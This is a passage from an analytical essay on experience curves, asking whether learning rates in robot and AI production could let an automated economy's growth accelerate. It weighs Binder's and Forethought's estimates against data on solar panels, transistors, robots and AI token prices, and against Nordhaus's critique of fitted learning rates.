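| People consume part of the output | 32% | 2.2 | 57% | 1.2 |

The cost of replacing workers makes little difference to the growth rate. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces labour costing $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years with plants running their current hours. Data from other rich countries give similar growth rates.

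Binder and Forethought agree on roughly a year, but their estimates are not independent, since Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with capital. Binder's estimate is stronger evidence because it includes the mines, power stations and transport that manufacturers depend on.

Today's economy has the wrong mix of output for such growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition and measures it by energy output, since everything needs energy and power generation is slow to expand. If the economy invests half its output and construction takes half a year, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. This acceleration comes only from correcting the mix, so it ends once the mix is right.

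With fixed technology, the economy then grows exponentially. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says his figures leave out the savings from producing at greater volume. Suppose experience halved the machines needed in both sectors of the example. The economy would then need $70 of machines to produce the same $100 of output. Replacements would take $7, leaving $93 to reinvest, so growth would be 93/70, or 133% a year. An experience curve would keep halving the machines needed, raising the growth rate each time.

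### Whether experience saves the right inputs

Past experience may have lowered costs in ways that do not speed up growth from reinvestment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied his method to older American tables and found that the maximum growth rate had more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers had become more productive mainly by replacing workers with machines. This made products cheaper, but each unit of output needed more capital, so the economy's equipment took longer to reproduce itself.

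Suppose a product costs $60 in labour and $40 in equipment, and a new method changes this to $20 and $50. The cost falls by 30%. Binder estimates that robots and computers could do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. At 8% of the present wage, the old method would cost $44.80 and the new one $51.60, so the same innovation would raise the cost by 15%. Learning rates that firms achieved while paying human wages, including Wright's original rate for labour alone, therefore can't be assumed to hold in an economy without those wages.

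Binder answers that firms saved labour because it was expensive, and would save equipment instead if labour were cheap. He estimates that an automated economy could double every four to eight months by choosing again among existing and historical methods. This is reasonable, but the gain from switching methods comes only once. Growth would accelerate further only if experience kept reducing the equipment, energy and materials needed to make each new machine. Solar panels show that this can happen, since they are capital goods and their price has fallen by much more than labour savings can explain. How fast this would happen across a whole automated economy is unknown, and I expect the rate to differ from the rate in ordinary price data.

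### Would superhuman AI steepen the curve?

Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* also questioned whether an experience curve from human industry would apply to machines much more intelligent than people. One argued that superhuman AI would have a steeper curve because it would need fewer experiments and less practice. Forethought replied that such an AI might learn ten times as much from each unit produced, but that this would shift the curve without changing its slope.

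The algebra supports Forethought on this point. If every unit teaches as much as ten did before, cost becomes

c = c1 × (10N)^(−a) = 10^(−a) × c1 × N^(−a)

At a learning rate of 20%, 10^(−a) is 0.48, so cost drops once by 52%, and each further doubling of cumulative output still lowers it by 20%. In Forethought's example, if human-level learning gives a doubling time of one month at 100 billion robots, superhuman learning reaches that doubling time at 10 billion.

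The reader was not persuaded, and asked about the opposite case, in which ten-year-olds made the robots and might need only to make ten times as many to match a competent firm's price. Forethought thought the children might get stuck at a very high cost or never make a working robot. But it found a permanently steeper curve strange, because the AI's advantage per unit would have to keep growing, from tenfold at first to more than a thousandfold later. The reader replied that an advantage does grow this way when one producer gets stuck and another doesn't. The reader added that modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures to reach the same design.

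Forethought saw such cases as people reaching a ceiling while the AI continues along the same curve. But it acknowledged that an AI might discover better ways of learning, as people did with the scientific method, and that a series of such discoveries would make the curve look steeper.

Forethought's objection is strong. Suppose an AI had twice the usual exponent, which would raise the learning rate from 20% to 36%. A thousandfold increase in output would then cut its costs as much as a millionfold increase would cut human producers' costs. By that point, the AI would have to have learned a thousand times as much from each unit as human producers would. This could happen if the AI kept improving, but the extra progress would then come more from AI research than from making robots.

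A one-time gain can also look like a steeper curve for a while. If the tenfold learning applies only to new units, the first doubling of output cuts cost by 54%, the next by 28% and the third by 23%, before the rate settles back to 20%. A few years of data might not be enough to tell the two theories apart.

They also differ less in their effect on timing than the argument suggests. If the first doubling takes one year and the learning rate is 20%, the reinvestment formula reaches its singularity in five years. An immediate tenfold gain in learning shortens this to 2.4 years, and doubling the exponent shortens it to 2.8 years.

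### Factories, components and construction time

Robots can't speed up their own production much until there are a lot of them, which will take time. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly robot production is growing now.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
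| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the figure for humanoids, though it looks like early support for the industrial explosion. The numbers are tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work so far. Robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, double more slowly than anything else in the table.

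Demand would be far greater if robots could do most manual jobs. To judge how manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at six wartime surges. American fighter plane production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War. They conclude that such shocks multiply the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, which would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. The range of multipliers covers only the four cases they consider most comparable, and omits American synthetic rubber, where the factor was multiplied by 4.65, and drones for the war in Ukraine, where it was multiplied by only 1.19. With all six cases, the doubling time for drones could be from about 5 to 20 months.

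New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China when funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take as little as 6 months. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times the 2025 output, if all of them went into humanoids. Denain and Rivière think makers could expand this supply, and that production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027.

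They mostly leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion. Their study is therefore evidence of how long the feedback loop would take to start, but provides little evidence of how fast it would run afterwards. Shortages of factories and gears delay the explosion by some years but don't stop it.

Construction time has a more lasting effect, because it recurs with every generation of machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a formula for an economy with one kind of capital:

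g = ρ × e^(−gτ)

Here ρ is the growth rate if new capital starts work immediately, and τ is the delay before it does. When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to ρ. When the delay is long, cheaper machines raise g much less. Suppose the delay is always half a year.

| Growth rate without the delay (ρ) | Actual growth rate (g) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 0.70 per year | 12 months |
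| 10 per year | 2.7 per year | 3 months |
| 100 per year | 5.7 per year | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 per year | 9.3 per year | 4 weeks |

With a fixed delay, making machines a thousand times cheaper speeds up growth only 13-fold. The delay therefore rules out a singularity, but growth keeps accelerating as long as costs keep falling, and output rises roughly doubly exponentially. Experience might also shorten the delay, as robots learn to build factories faster.

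### Energy, materials and costs that stop falling

If one cost never falls, growth eventually becomes exponential again. In the two-sector example, suppose machine factories become endlessly more productive, while each machine still takes the same energy to make and each unit of energy still requires the same power plants. For every $100 of yearly output, the value of the machines needed in factories falls from $100 toward zero, but $40 of power plants is still needed. Growth rises from 61% a year and levels off at 240%, a doubling time of three and a half months.

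Energy is a plausible candidate for this role. An energy source's payback time is how long it takes to supply the energy needed to replace it, and the growth rate it can support is at most one divided by that time. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a solar-powered economy using today's panels has a payback time of 1.6 years for electricity, counting all inputs from other industries. Such an economy could double no faster than every 1.1 years, however cheap its robots were.

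Better panels would relax this limit. Today's panels contain a lot of material because they have to last for decades, but an economy that doubles every few months wouldn't need them to last that long. Binder sketches a thin plastic solar film that robots would unroll over the ground and replace after a year. After accounting for cables, batteries, factories and delays, he finds that such a system could double no faster than every ten days to a month. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

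Physics makes it hard to go much further, because every kilogram of metal or plastic takes a minimum amount of energy to produce, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Panels and cables can get thinner, but not indefinitely. If Binder is right, growth in such an economy would accelerate from yearly doublings to doublings every few weeks and then become exponential. He has calculated this limit only for energy, and thinks complex products such as chips and robots might be slower to reproduce.

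A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chips would be the main obstacle, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could build extra chip capacity to make up for long lead times. This reply addresses cost better than time, because even a small input can delay everything else if nobody can expand its supply quickly.

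Raw materials are a weaker objection in the near term. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by about two percentage points over the first several doublings. Oil is the exception, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would slow growth, making the doubling time closer to two years than one.

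Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that raw materials have never held back growth, and that extra machines and labour can extract more of them. But scarce farmland kept most people poor for thousands of years. Earth's materials and energy are also finite. Unlike a cost floor, a finite supply eventually ends growth, though only after many doublings.

### Human tasks, regulation and demand

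Some jobs might resist automation. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If the first doubling took one year and the learning rate was 20%, this growth would take about three years, and output would then be doubling every four and a half months. If nobody had automated the remaining task by then, the acceleration would end rather than just be delayed. Growth would slow sharply, as in Arrow's model, because it would again depend on the number of workers.

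Regulation can lengthen construction time through slow permits, while a permanent limit on yearly expansion would hold growth to an exponential or stop it. Binder doubts that such a limit would last, because any country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. If two equal countries could both grow at 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the industrial output after two years.

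That is an argument about incentives, and the input-output tables can't confirm it. Governments might agree to restrain one another if they feared the consequences enough. Grilo (2026) accepts in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks his analyses reveal "very little about its likelihood".

Demand raises a similar problem. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. In the short run, there is plenty to buy. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, and consumption would double with it. Consuming a constant share of output delays acceleration but does not prevent it.

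The result changes if people lose interest in expansion as they grow richer. With a learning rate of 20%, growth slows unless each doubling of cumulative output brings at least 60% more resources for further production. Consumers might not want that much more after the first few doublings. Other replies to the reader suggested that governments in an arms race would, as would people determined to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion.

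## How often cost halves with each doubling of output

Hardly any product has halved in cost with each doubling of cumulative output, the rate needed for exponential growth on a fixed budget. BCG's 1968 essay gave the typical fall as 20 to 30% per doubling, and textbooks usually summarise BCG's work from the 1970s as 10 to 25%. Later researchers collected many more learning rates, most of them in much the same range.

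Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, reviews several of these collections. In 108 cases from individual firms, which Dutton and Thomas gathered in 1984, the average exponent was about 1/3, a learning rate of 21%. For the 62 industry-wide series of Nagy and colleagues, the averages by sector run from 0.27 to 0.47, or 17 to 28% per doubling. Weiss and colleagues (2010) reviewed another 331 analyses, of energy technologies and other manufacturing. None of these 501 estimates reaches an exponent of 1. (The collections probably overlap, so there are fewer than 501 independent cases.)

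### The products nearest the line

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a later study of mostly the same data, seven of the 51 products do have exponents above 1, meaning their cost more than halves with each doubling of cumulative output. The median exponent is 0.61, a learning rate of 34%, which is also higher than the sector averages from 2013.

Much of the difference comes from the study's assumption that, before the records began, output had always grown at the rate seen in the data. Milk production grew by only 0.8% a year, so this adds about 125 years' worth of output before the first year on record. Cumulative output then grows very slowly, and an improvement of 2% a year gives milk an exponent of 2.6. If the count started in the first year of data instead, cumulative output would rise about 108-fold over the 78 years, and the exponent would be about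 0.33. For transistors, whose output grew by about 80% a year, the same assumption adds only 1.3 years of output and hardly matters.

Some correction is needed, since farmers sold milk long before anyone kept these records. But the correction leaves very little experience from which to estimate a slope. The table lists the seven products above the line and the six closest below it. The approximate 95% ranges are calculated from the scatter the study reports around each fitted line, and the last column shows how many times cumulative output doubled during the record.

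| Product | Exponent (a) | Approximate 95% range | Doublings in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2.83 | 2.0 to 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Milk | 2.59 | 1.8 to 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 1.68 | 0.8 to 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Neoprene rubber | 1.45 | 0.6 to 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Phthalic anhydride | 1.20 | −0.2 to 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Titanium dioxide | 1.19 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Sodium | 1.18 | 0.1 to 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Pentaerythritol | 0.95 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 1.4 |
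| Methanol | 0.92 | 0.1 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Hard disks | 0.91 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 16 |
| Geothermal electricity | 0.91 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Phenol | 0.85 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Transistors | 0.85 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 31 |

For six of the seven products above the line, cumulative output did not double even once. The estimate that the cost of isopropyl alcohol more than halves with each doubling is extrapolated from about a quarter of a doubling. Only cars and milk are clearly above 1, and they are the two series for which the study measures performance instead of cost.

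Hard disks and transistors are much better evidence, because their output doubled many times. The range for hard disks includes 1, which agrees with BCG's later figure of about 50% per doubling between 1980 and 2002. The cost of transistors probably fell by slightly less than half with each doubling, with a learning rate of around 44%.

### What happens to spending at the halving line

There is a quick way to check such figures, which needs only the growth of output and of revenue. Suppose that a product's yearly output grows at a steady rate g. Cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate, so with an exponent a the price falls at the rate ag, if price moves in step with cost. Revenue is price times quantity, and its growth rate s is therefore

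s = g − ag

which rearranges to

a = 1 − s/g

If output grows by 60% a year and revenue by 20%, the price must be falling by 40% a year. The exponent is then 1 − 20/60 = 0.67, and the learning rate is 37%. (These are continuously compounded rates, as are those in the next table.)

The table applies the identity to six products from the same study. Spending growth is the growth in output minus the yearly fall in price.

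| Product | Output growth | Fall in price | Spending growth | a from the identity | a as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 59.0% | 59.3% | −0.3% | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| Transistors | 58.5% | 49.8% | 8.7% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 62.6% | 44.6% | 18.0% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Solar panels | 31.5% | 12.1% | 19.4% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 13.7% | 3.6% | 10.1% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Wind turbines | 33.6% | 3.8% | 29.8% | 0.11 | 0.07 |

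Hard disks come close to the borderline case of a fixed budget and a learning rate of 50%. Buyers spent about the same each year in real terms, while the storage they bought grew exponentially. For wind turbines, nearly all the growth in output came from higher spending.

If output grows at a steady exponential rate, an exponent a above 1 means that total spending on the product shrinks as output grows. That would be unusual for a successful technology, which helps explain why such high exponents are so rare. If spending does not shrink, an exponent above 1 makes output growth accelerate, as it does under a fixed budget. A long record of steady exponential growth with stable or rising spending is therefore evidence that a is no higher than 1.

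The reverse doesn't hold. A mature product with constant output and a falling price also brings in less revenue each year, whatever its exponent. The identity doesn't apply to such a product because its cumulative output keeps growing while its yearly output stays the same.

### Chips or transistors

The exponent for semiconductors depends on whether one counts chips or the transistors on them. A Scientific American blog post calls the learning curve "as near a law of nature as exists" in manufacturing and states it in terms of cost per switch, meaning per transistor. Counting transistors makes progress look far steeper than counting chips would.

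The learning rate depends on the unit used to measure output. Suppose a company sells 10% more chips every year at a constant price. The cost per chip never falls, so the exponent and the learning rate are both 0. Now suppose the number of transistors on each chip grows by 40% a year. The company's output of transistors grows by 50% a year and the price of each falls by 40%, so the exponent is 40/50 = 0.8 and the learning rate is 43%.

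In general, if the content of each unit grows at a rate u, the exponent measured by content is

a = 1 − s/(g + u)

Spending growth, s, is the same whichever unit one counts, so a larger u brings the exponent closer to 1 but cannot take it past 1 while spending grows. Storage and transistors are so near the halving line, while beer and aluminium are far below it, partly because the content of a disk or chip can grow much faster than the content of a bottle.

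A steep curve per transistor is also weaker evidence of runaway growth than it seems. When output brings in further resources, the threshold for runaway growth is a + h = 1, where h measures how strongly resources rise with cumulative output. If the growth in spending on chips comes entirely from the use of earlier chips, then h is s divided by the growth of output. Counting chips gives a = 0 and h = 1, and counting transistors gives a = 0.8 and h = 0.2. The sum is 1 in both cases because each transistor brings in less money as it gets cheaper, and the two changes cancel.

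Neither unit is ideal. Nagy and colleagues required every product in their database to keep the same functional unit, but they acknowledge that a modern transistor may perform quite differently from an early one. Nobody buys a modern processor's transistors individually, either. The best unit would be the service buyers want, such as a finished calculation, but that is harder to count.

### What counts as the same product

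A similar problem is deciding which units to add together. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows this for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. One of the two main types uses mostly cheap metals such as nickel, and the other needs platinum and iridium. If factories making one type learn little that helps with the other, each type has its own experience curve. If China and Western countries also stop sharing knowledge, there could be four curves.

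Suppose producers have installed 15 gigawatts of an established type and one gigawatt of a new type, and the new type then grows to 16 gigawatts. The new type has doubled four times, so at a learning rate of 20% its cost has fallen by 59%. Someone who counts both types together sees total capacity rise only from 16 to 31 gigawatts, slightly less than one doubling. The same 59% fall then looks like a learning rate of about 61%, well above the 50% at which cost halves with each doubling. Counting too broad a category makes a new product's curve look too steep, so an apparent learning rate above 50% is a reason to check how the author defined cumulative output.

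New technologies often have no measured learning rate. Atouife and Jenkins use a 20% fall in cost per doubling for the core of the electrolyser, with 15% and 25% as alternatives. These differences compound, so after ten doublings the cost would be 20% of its starting value at the 15% rate, 11% at 20%, and 6% at 25%.

### Solar panels, batteries, memory and DNA sequencing

Solar panels have one of the best-documented experience curves. The series in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* covers 41 years and about 18 doublings of cumulative output. Its exponent of 0.38 corresponds to a learning rate of 23%, with an approximate 95% range of 16 to 30%. The estimate is close to the 20% in earlier examples, and the whole range is well below the 50% needed for cost to halve with each doubling.

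The curve is for panels, which factories make in bulk and sell worldwide. A working solar installation also needs design, permits and labour on site. According to Atouife and Jenkins, these other costs have often fallen more slowly than the cost of panels. Experience with them is also more local, so a country can buy cheap panels without getting another country's low installation costs. For rooftop systems, these other costs remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

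Lithium-ion battery packs resemble panels in this respect, because most of their savings come from better design and manufacturing, wherever people use them. Their published learning rates are also mostly around 20%. So two of the technologies most often cited as examples of rapid learning take about three doublings of cumulative output to halve in cost.

DRAM, the working memory of computers, had a higher learning rate. Its exponent of 0.68 means a learning rate of 38% over 37 years, with a range of roughly 28 to 46%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) found that DRAM capacity per dollar had grown almost exactly exponentially for many years but had recently slowed. That slowdown doesn't necessarily mean the learning rate fell, because output may have been growing more slowly too.

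DNA sequencing might be the strongest candidate for a learning rate of 50%. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to roughly $1,000 by 2019. But the study of 51 products could not include sequencing because it had no data on output, which an experience curve requires.

The revenue identity still allows a guess at the exponent. The price fell 100,000-fold, so if spending on sequencing rose tenfold over the same period, output must have risen a millionfold. The exponent would then be about 5/6, or 0.83, which gives a learning rate of 44%, about the same as for transistors. If spending rose a hundredfold, the exponent would be 0.71 and the learning rate 39%. The price would have more than halved with each doubling of output only if total spending had fallen, and sequencing grew from a few large public projects into a commercial industry during those years.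 The price therefore probably fell by a little less than half with each doubling.

### Forethought's range and the evidence on robots

Forethought estimates that the cost of robots halves after one to five doublings of output. It based this range mostly on figures from other industries. The table lists the figures that measure output, with the learning rates they imply.

| Industry | Doublings to halve cost | Learning rate | Forethought's source |
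|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% | Nagy and colleagues (2013) |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% | Nagy and colleagues (2013) |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Nagy and colleagues (2013) |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% | Nagy and colleagues (2013) |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest |

Forethought also lists 3 doublings for the whole economy, 2 to 10 for agriculture, and 0.2 for Moore's law, all from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues. These are doublings of research effort rather than output, so they can't simply be averaged with the other figures.

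The middle of Forethought's range is well supported, since the sector averages from the 2013 study correspond to between 2.1 and 3.7 doublings. Support for the fast end is much weaker, because it depends on the individual chemical and hardware products with the steepest curves and on the figure for robots from ARK Invest, an American investment firm.

ARK Invest's *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* puts the learning rate for industrial robots at roughly 50% but, as Forethought points out, does not publish the raw data. ARK used the curve to forecast that a robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025, whereas BCG expected about $24,000. ARK also forecast that yearly sales would rise from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025.

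Sales fell far short of that. The consultancy Deloitte reports that they have stayed at roughly 500,000 a year since 2021. Its revenue figures imply an average price of a little over $21,000 in 2024, much closer to BCG's forecast than to ARK's. Lower sales mean fewer doublings, so the high price alone doesn't refute a 50% learning rate. But ARK's argument also included the prediction that cheap robots would attract millions of buyers, which failed.

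Deloitte's projection for 2030 doesn't fit a steep curve either. It has yearly sales reaching a million and revenue almost doubling from its 2024 level, which leaves the average price about where it was. On that path, makers would build four to five million more robots with hardly any fall in price. (An average can hide progress if buyers switch to more capable machines.)

Humanoid robots have become cheaper much faster. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts rapid technological disruption, reports that one leading manufacturer's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to about $25,000 in 2025. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that manufacturing costs fell by around 40% in a single year. RethinkX gives no output figures, but Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production was doubling about every six months. If cumulative output grew at that pace, it doubled four times while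 the price fell, which gives a learning rate of 26%, and twice while manufacturing costs fell, which gives 23%.

Both results are about half of ARK's rate and close to the rate for solar panels. They're rough, because one company's output may have grown faster or slower than the industry's, and its average price also falls if it introduces a smaller model. Even so, the sharp fall in the price of humanoids does not require an unusually steep curve, because output can double several times very quickly when it starts from almost nothing.

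Better estimates will require better records. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that robots have no standard list of components and that supply-chain data are poor. Most sales are between businesses, and private firms see no reason to publish what they buy or what it contains.

### Products that did not get cheaper

Collections of experience curves include few technologies that fail to fit the pattern. Yet Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Nuclear reactors have often been another example, and Nagy and colleagues did not expect coal-fired electricity to get cheaper.

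Researchers who want to fit an experience curve tend to look for products that have one. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* uses a database compiled largely from experience curves already in the literature, and it acknowledges that this is not a representative sample of products. The study started with 53 technologies that earlier work had selected because their costs had improved by a statistically significant amount, which excluded products with flat or erratic costs. It then dropped electric ranges because their output had not grown.

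This selection makes the average learning rate too high. Some omissions, such as DNA sequencing, lower it instead. But there are probably many more ordinary products with flat prices than missing technologies whose costs fell as fast as sequencing's, so learning rates of 50% would most likely be even rarer in a complete census.

Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) came closest to such a census in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"*. They used Indian manufacturers' accounts from 1988 to 2012, which had to include the quantity and revenue of each product sold. For each product, they compared the price with the total quantity each firm had made so far. They left out products already present in the first year because they couldn't know how much of these the firms had made before.

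Of the 25 products with published results, 13 became cheaper as firms gained experience and 12 became more expensive. The price of pollution-control equipment fell the most, by 29% per doubling. Prices fell by 23% for washing machines, 14% for refrigerators, 11% for passenger cars and 6% for detergents. The refrigerator figure suggests that Our World in Data's claim about refrigerators does not hold everywhere. The largest price increases per doubling were 35% for generators, 48% for valves and regulators for cooking gas, and 52% for material-handling equipment.

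Higher profit margins don't seem to explain the price increases. Among 1,620 firms that made only one product, Dosi and colleagues found that price moved almost one for one with unit cost. They think prices rose because the products were getting better. A firm that keeps introducing more powerful generators may make each model more efficiently even as its average price rises. Rising prices were more common in science-based industries and among makers of specialised machinery, where new products matter most. Within each broad group of industries, firms that spent more on research were also more likely to have rising prices. This evidence is circumstantial because the firms' accounts do not record product quality.

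The inflation adjustment may also have contributed, because it used price indices for each industry. If all Indian makers of electrical goods became more efficient together, the adjustment would remove their shared progress. A product would then appear to get cheaper only if its price fell faster than prices in the rest of its industry.

The mean exponent in the Indian study points strongly in the opposite direction. Across all products, it is 1.60 in the direction of falling prices, with a standard deviation of 1.35. If the exponents follow roughly a bell curve, about two thirds of the products would have exponents above 1, meaning that their prices more than halve with each doubling of output. Pueyo also notes that a large share of the study's 1,938 estimates are above 1.

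Pueyo attributes this mainly to catching up. A firm that adopts methods already in use elsewhere can cut its costs quickly until it catches up. These savings come partly from other people's experience, so, as in the electrolyser example, cumulative output leaves out much of the experience that lowered the cost. Pueyo adds that many estimates are negative, a sign that influences other than experience distort the figures.

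Catching up explains some steep curves well, but a mean exponent of 1.60 is hard to believe for a whole country's manufacturing, because it implies that price falls 67% per doubling. A firm with constant output doubles its cumulative output three times between its second and sixteenth years, so its typical price would fall by 96% relative to the rest of its industry. The mean is also more than three times the steepest exponent among the 25 products in print. Until someone explains that gap, the results for individual products deserve more weight than the mean.

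### The price of using AI

An experience curve for AI would plot the price of using a model against total use so far. The natural unit of use is the token, the short piece of text by which providers charge. Providers publish their prices but only occasionally say how many tokens they have processed, so price is much easier to track than cumulative output.

Suppose the number of tokens grows tenfold each year and spending triples. By the revenue identity, the average price then falls by 70% a year, faster than for any product in the tables above. But the exponent is only 1 − ln 3/ln 10 = 0.52, a learning rate of 30%, because output doubles more than three times a year. For the learning rate to reach 50% with the same growth in tokens, spending would have to stay flat, which means the price would fall by 90% a year.

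Counting tokens probably understates progress, since a token from a newer model can do more. If each token did three times the work of one from the year before, the exponent would rise to 0.68 and the learning rate to 37%. That is still below an exponent of 1, at which cost halves with each doubling of output. The exponent must stay below 1 as long as customers' spending rises and the use of AI grows at a steady rate. It could exceed 1 while spending rose only if that growth rate kept increasing.

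## Whether producing more is what lowers cost

Even if a product's cost has fallen by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, deliberately doubling that output might not make the product 20% cheaper. Cheaper products sell more, so a falling cost can raise output even if output does nothing to lower cost. Inventions made elsewhere, research spending and factory size also tend to increase over the same years as cumulative output. Fitting an experience curve without these factors attributes their effects on cost to output.

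Whether producing more lowers cost may not matter for a forecast, as long as everything keeps growing together. But the feedback arguments depend on extra output causing lower cost. Under full reinvestment, growth reached a singularity when experience lowered cost, but not when cost fell with time. The relevant exponent for those arguments is therefore the causal one, which measures how much cost would fall if people made more of the product and nothing else changed.

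### Nordhaus's critique

In *The Perils of the Learning Model*, Nordhaus showed that a fitted exponent can be large even if nobody learns anything. Suppose cost falls at a rate m a year for outside reasons, and price falls with it. Demand grows at a rate z for reasons unrelated to price, and buyers respond to the lower price with an elasticity ε. Output then grows at z + εm. By Sahal's identity, anyone who plots cost against cumulative output will find

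fitted a = m/(z + εm)

With m = 5%, z = 3% and ε = 1, output grows by 8% a year. The fitted exponent is 0.63, an apparent learning rate of 35%, although the true rate is zero. A government that paid for extra production would therefore not make the product cheaper.

If experience also lowers cost, with a true exponent a, the result becomes

fitted a = (m + az)/(z + εm)

In the example, the fitted exponent is 0.625 + 0.375a. Increasing the true learning rate from zero to 20% would raise the apparent rate only from 35% to 40%, and noisy data could easily hide that difference. The fitted exponent is too high whenever outside progress lowers cost and aε is below 1.

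The problem is worst for the products that seem closest to the halving line. When ε is 1, the fitted exponent is a weighted average of 1 and the true exponent, with weights m and z. If buyers also have a fixed budget, z is zero and the fitted exponent is exactly 1, whatever the true exponent is. Total spending on hard disks barely changed while output grew by 59% a year, so their curve would be about equally steep whether disk makers had learned a great deal from production or nothing.

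In 2012, Thompson simulated data in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from year to year, and buyers responded to price. Standard regressions on these data still found an effect of experience.

Time and cumulative output rise almost in step, so including both in the equation usually fails to separate their effects on cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that when Nordhaus added a time trend, some exponents changed more than tenfold, and many lay far outside the plausible range of 0 to 0.5. It mentions a similar problem in Levitt and colleagues' (2013) study of defects at a car plant, where the coefficients on time and experience had opposite signs in weekly data but not in the larger set of daily data.

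### The forecasting contests

A formula based on the cause of falling costs should forecast them better than other formulas. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on their 62 technologies. In the table, q is the current year's output, t is time, and b, a, m and s are constants they estimated for each technology.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| log c = b − a log N | Cumulative output (Wright's law) | Best, by a small margin |
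| log c = b − a log(N − q) | Cumulative output up to the year before | Similar to Wright's law |
| log c = b − mt | Time (Moore's law) | Slightly worse over long periods |
| log c = b − s log q | This year's output | Worse over short periods |
| log c = b − s log q − a log(N − q) | This year's output and earlier cumulative output | Worse over long periods |
| log c = b − mt − a log N | Time and cumulative output | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

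Their method was hindcasting, which means making forecasts as if from a past year. For example, they would fit a formula to the data up to 1980, forecast the cost in every later year on record, and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. Then they would move the starting year forward and repeat the process. They dropped the last formula in the table because its forecasts were too erratic, which is typical of a formula that fits the noise in past data. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors to compare.

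Forecasts were typically off by roughly 10% a year ahead and by a factor of 1.5 ten years ahead, whichever formula produced them. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Over long periods, Wright's law was more accurate than Moore's law, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Wright's law also had an advantage in the test. It predicts cost from cumulative output, and the test supplied actual future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. If low prices attract buyers, future output helps predict future prices even when it has no effect on cost. A narrow win under these conditions is weak evidence that production lowers cost.

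In the contest, the formula with only the current year's output did significantly worse over short periods, so cumulative output holds some information that current output lacks. The difference was small, though, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that economies of scale probably matter too. Their data included few falls in output, which would best separate the effect of scale from that of experience.

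*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* explains mathematically why the two laws perform so similarly. In its model, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost equals −a times the change in the logarithm of N, plus a random shock with variance σ². The shocks accumulate, so one bad year raises the cost in all later years. Suppose a forecaster estimates a from w yearly changes and looks H years ahead. If cumulative output always grows by the same percentage, the expected squared error is

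σ² × (H + H²/w)

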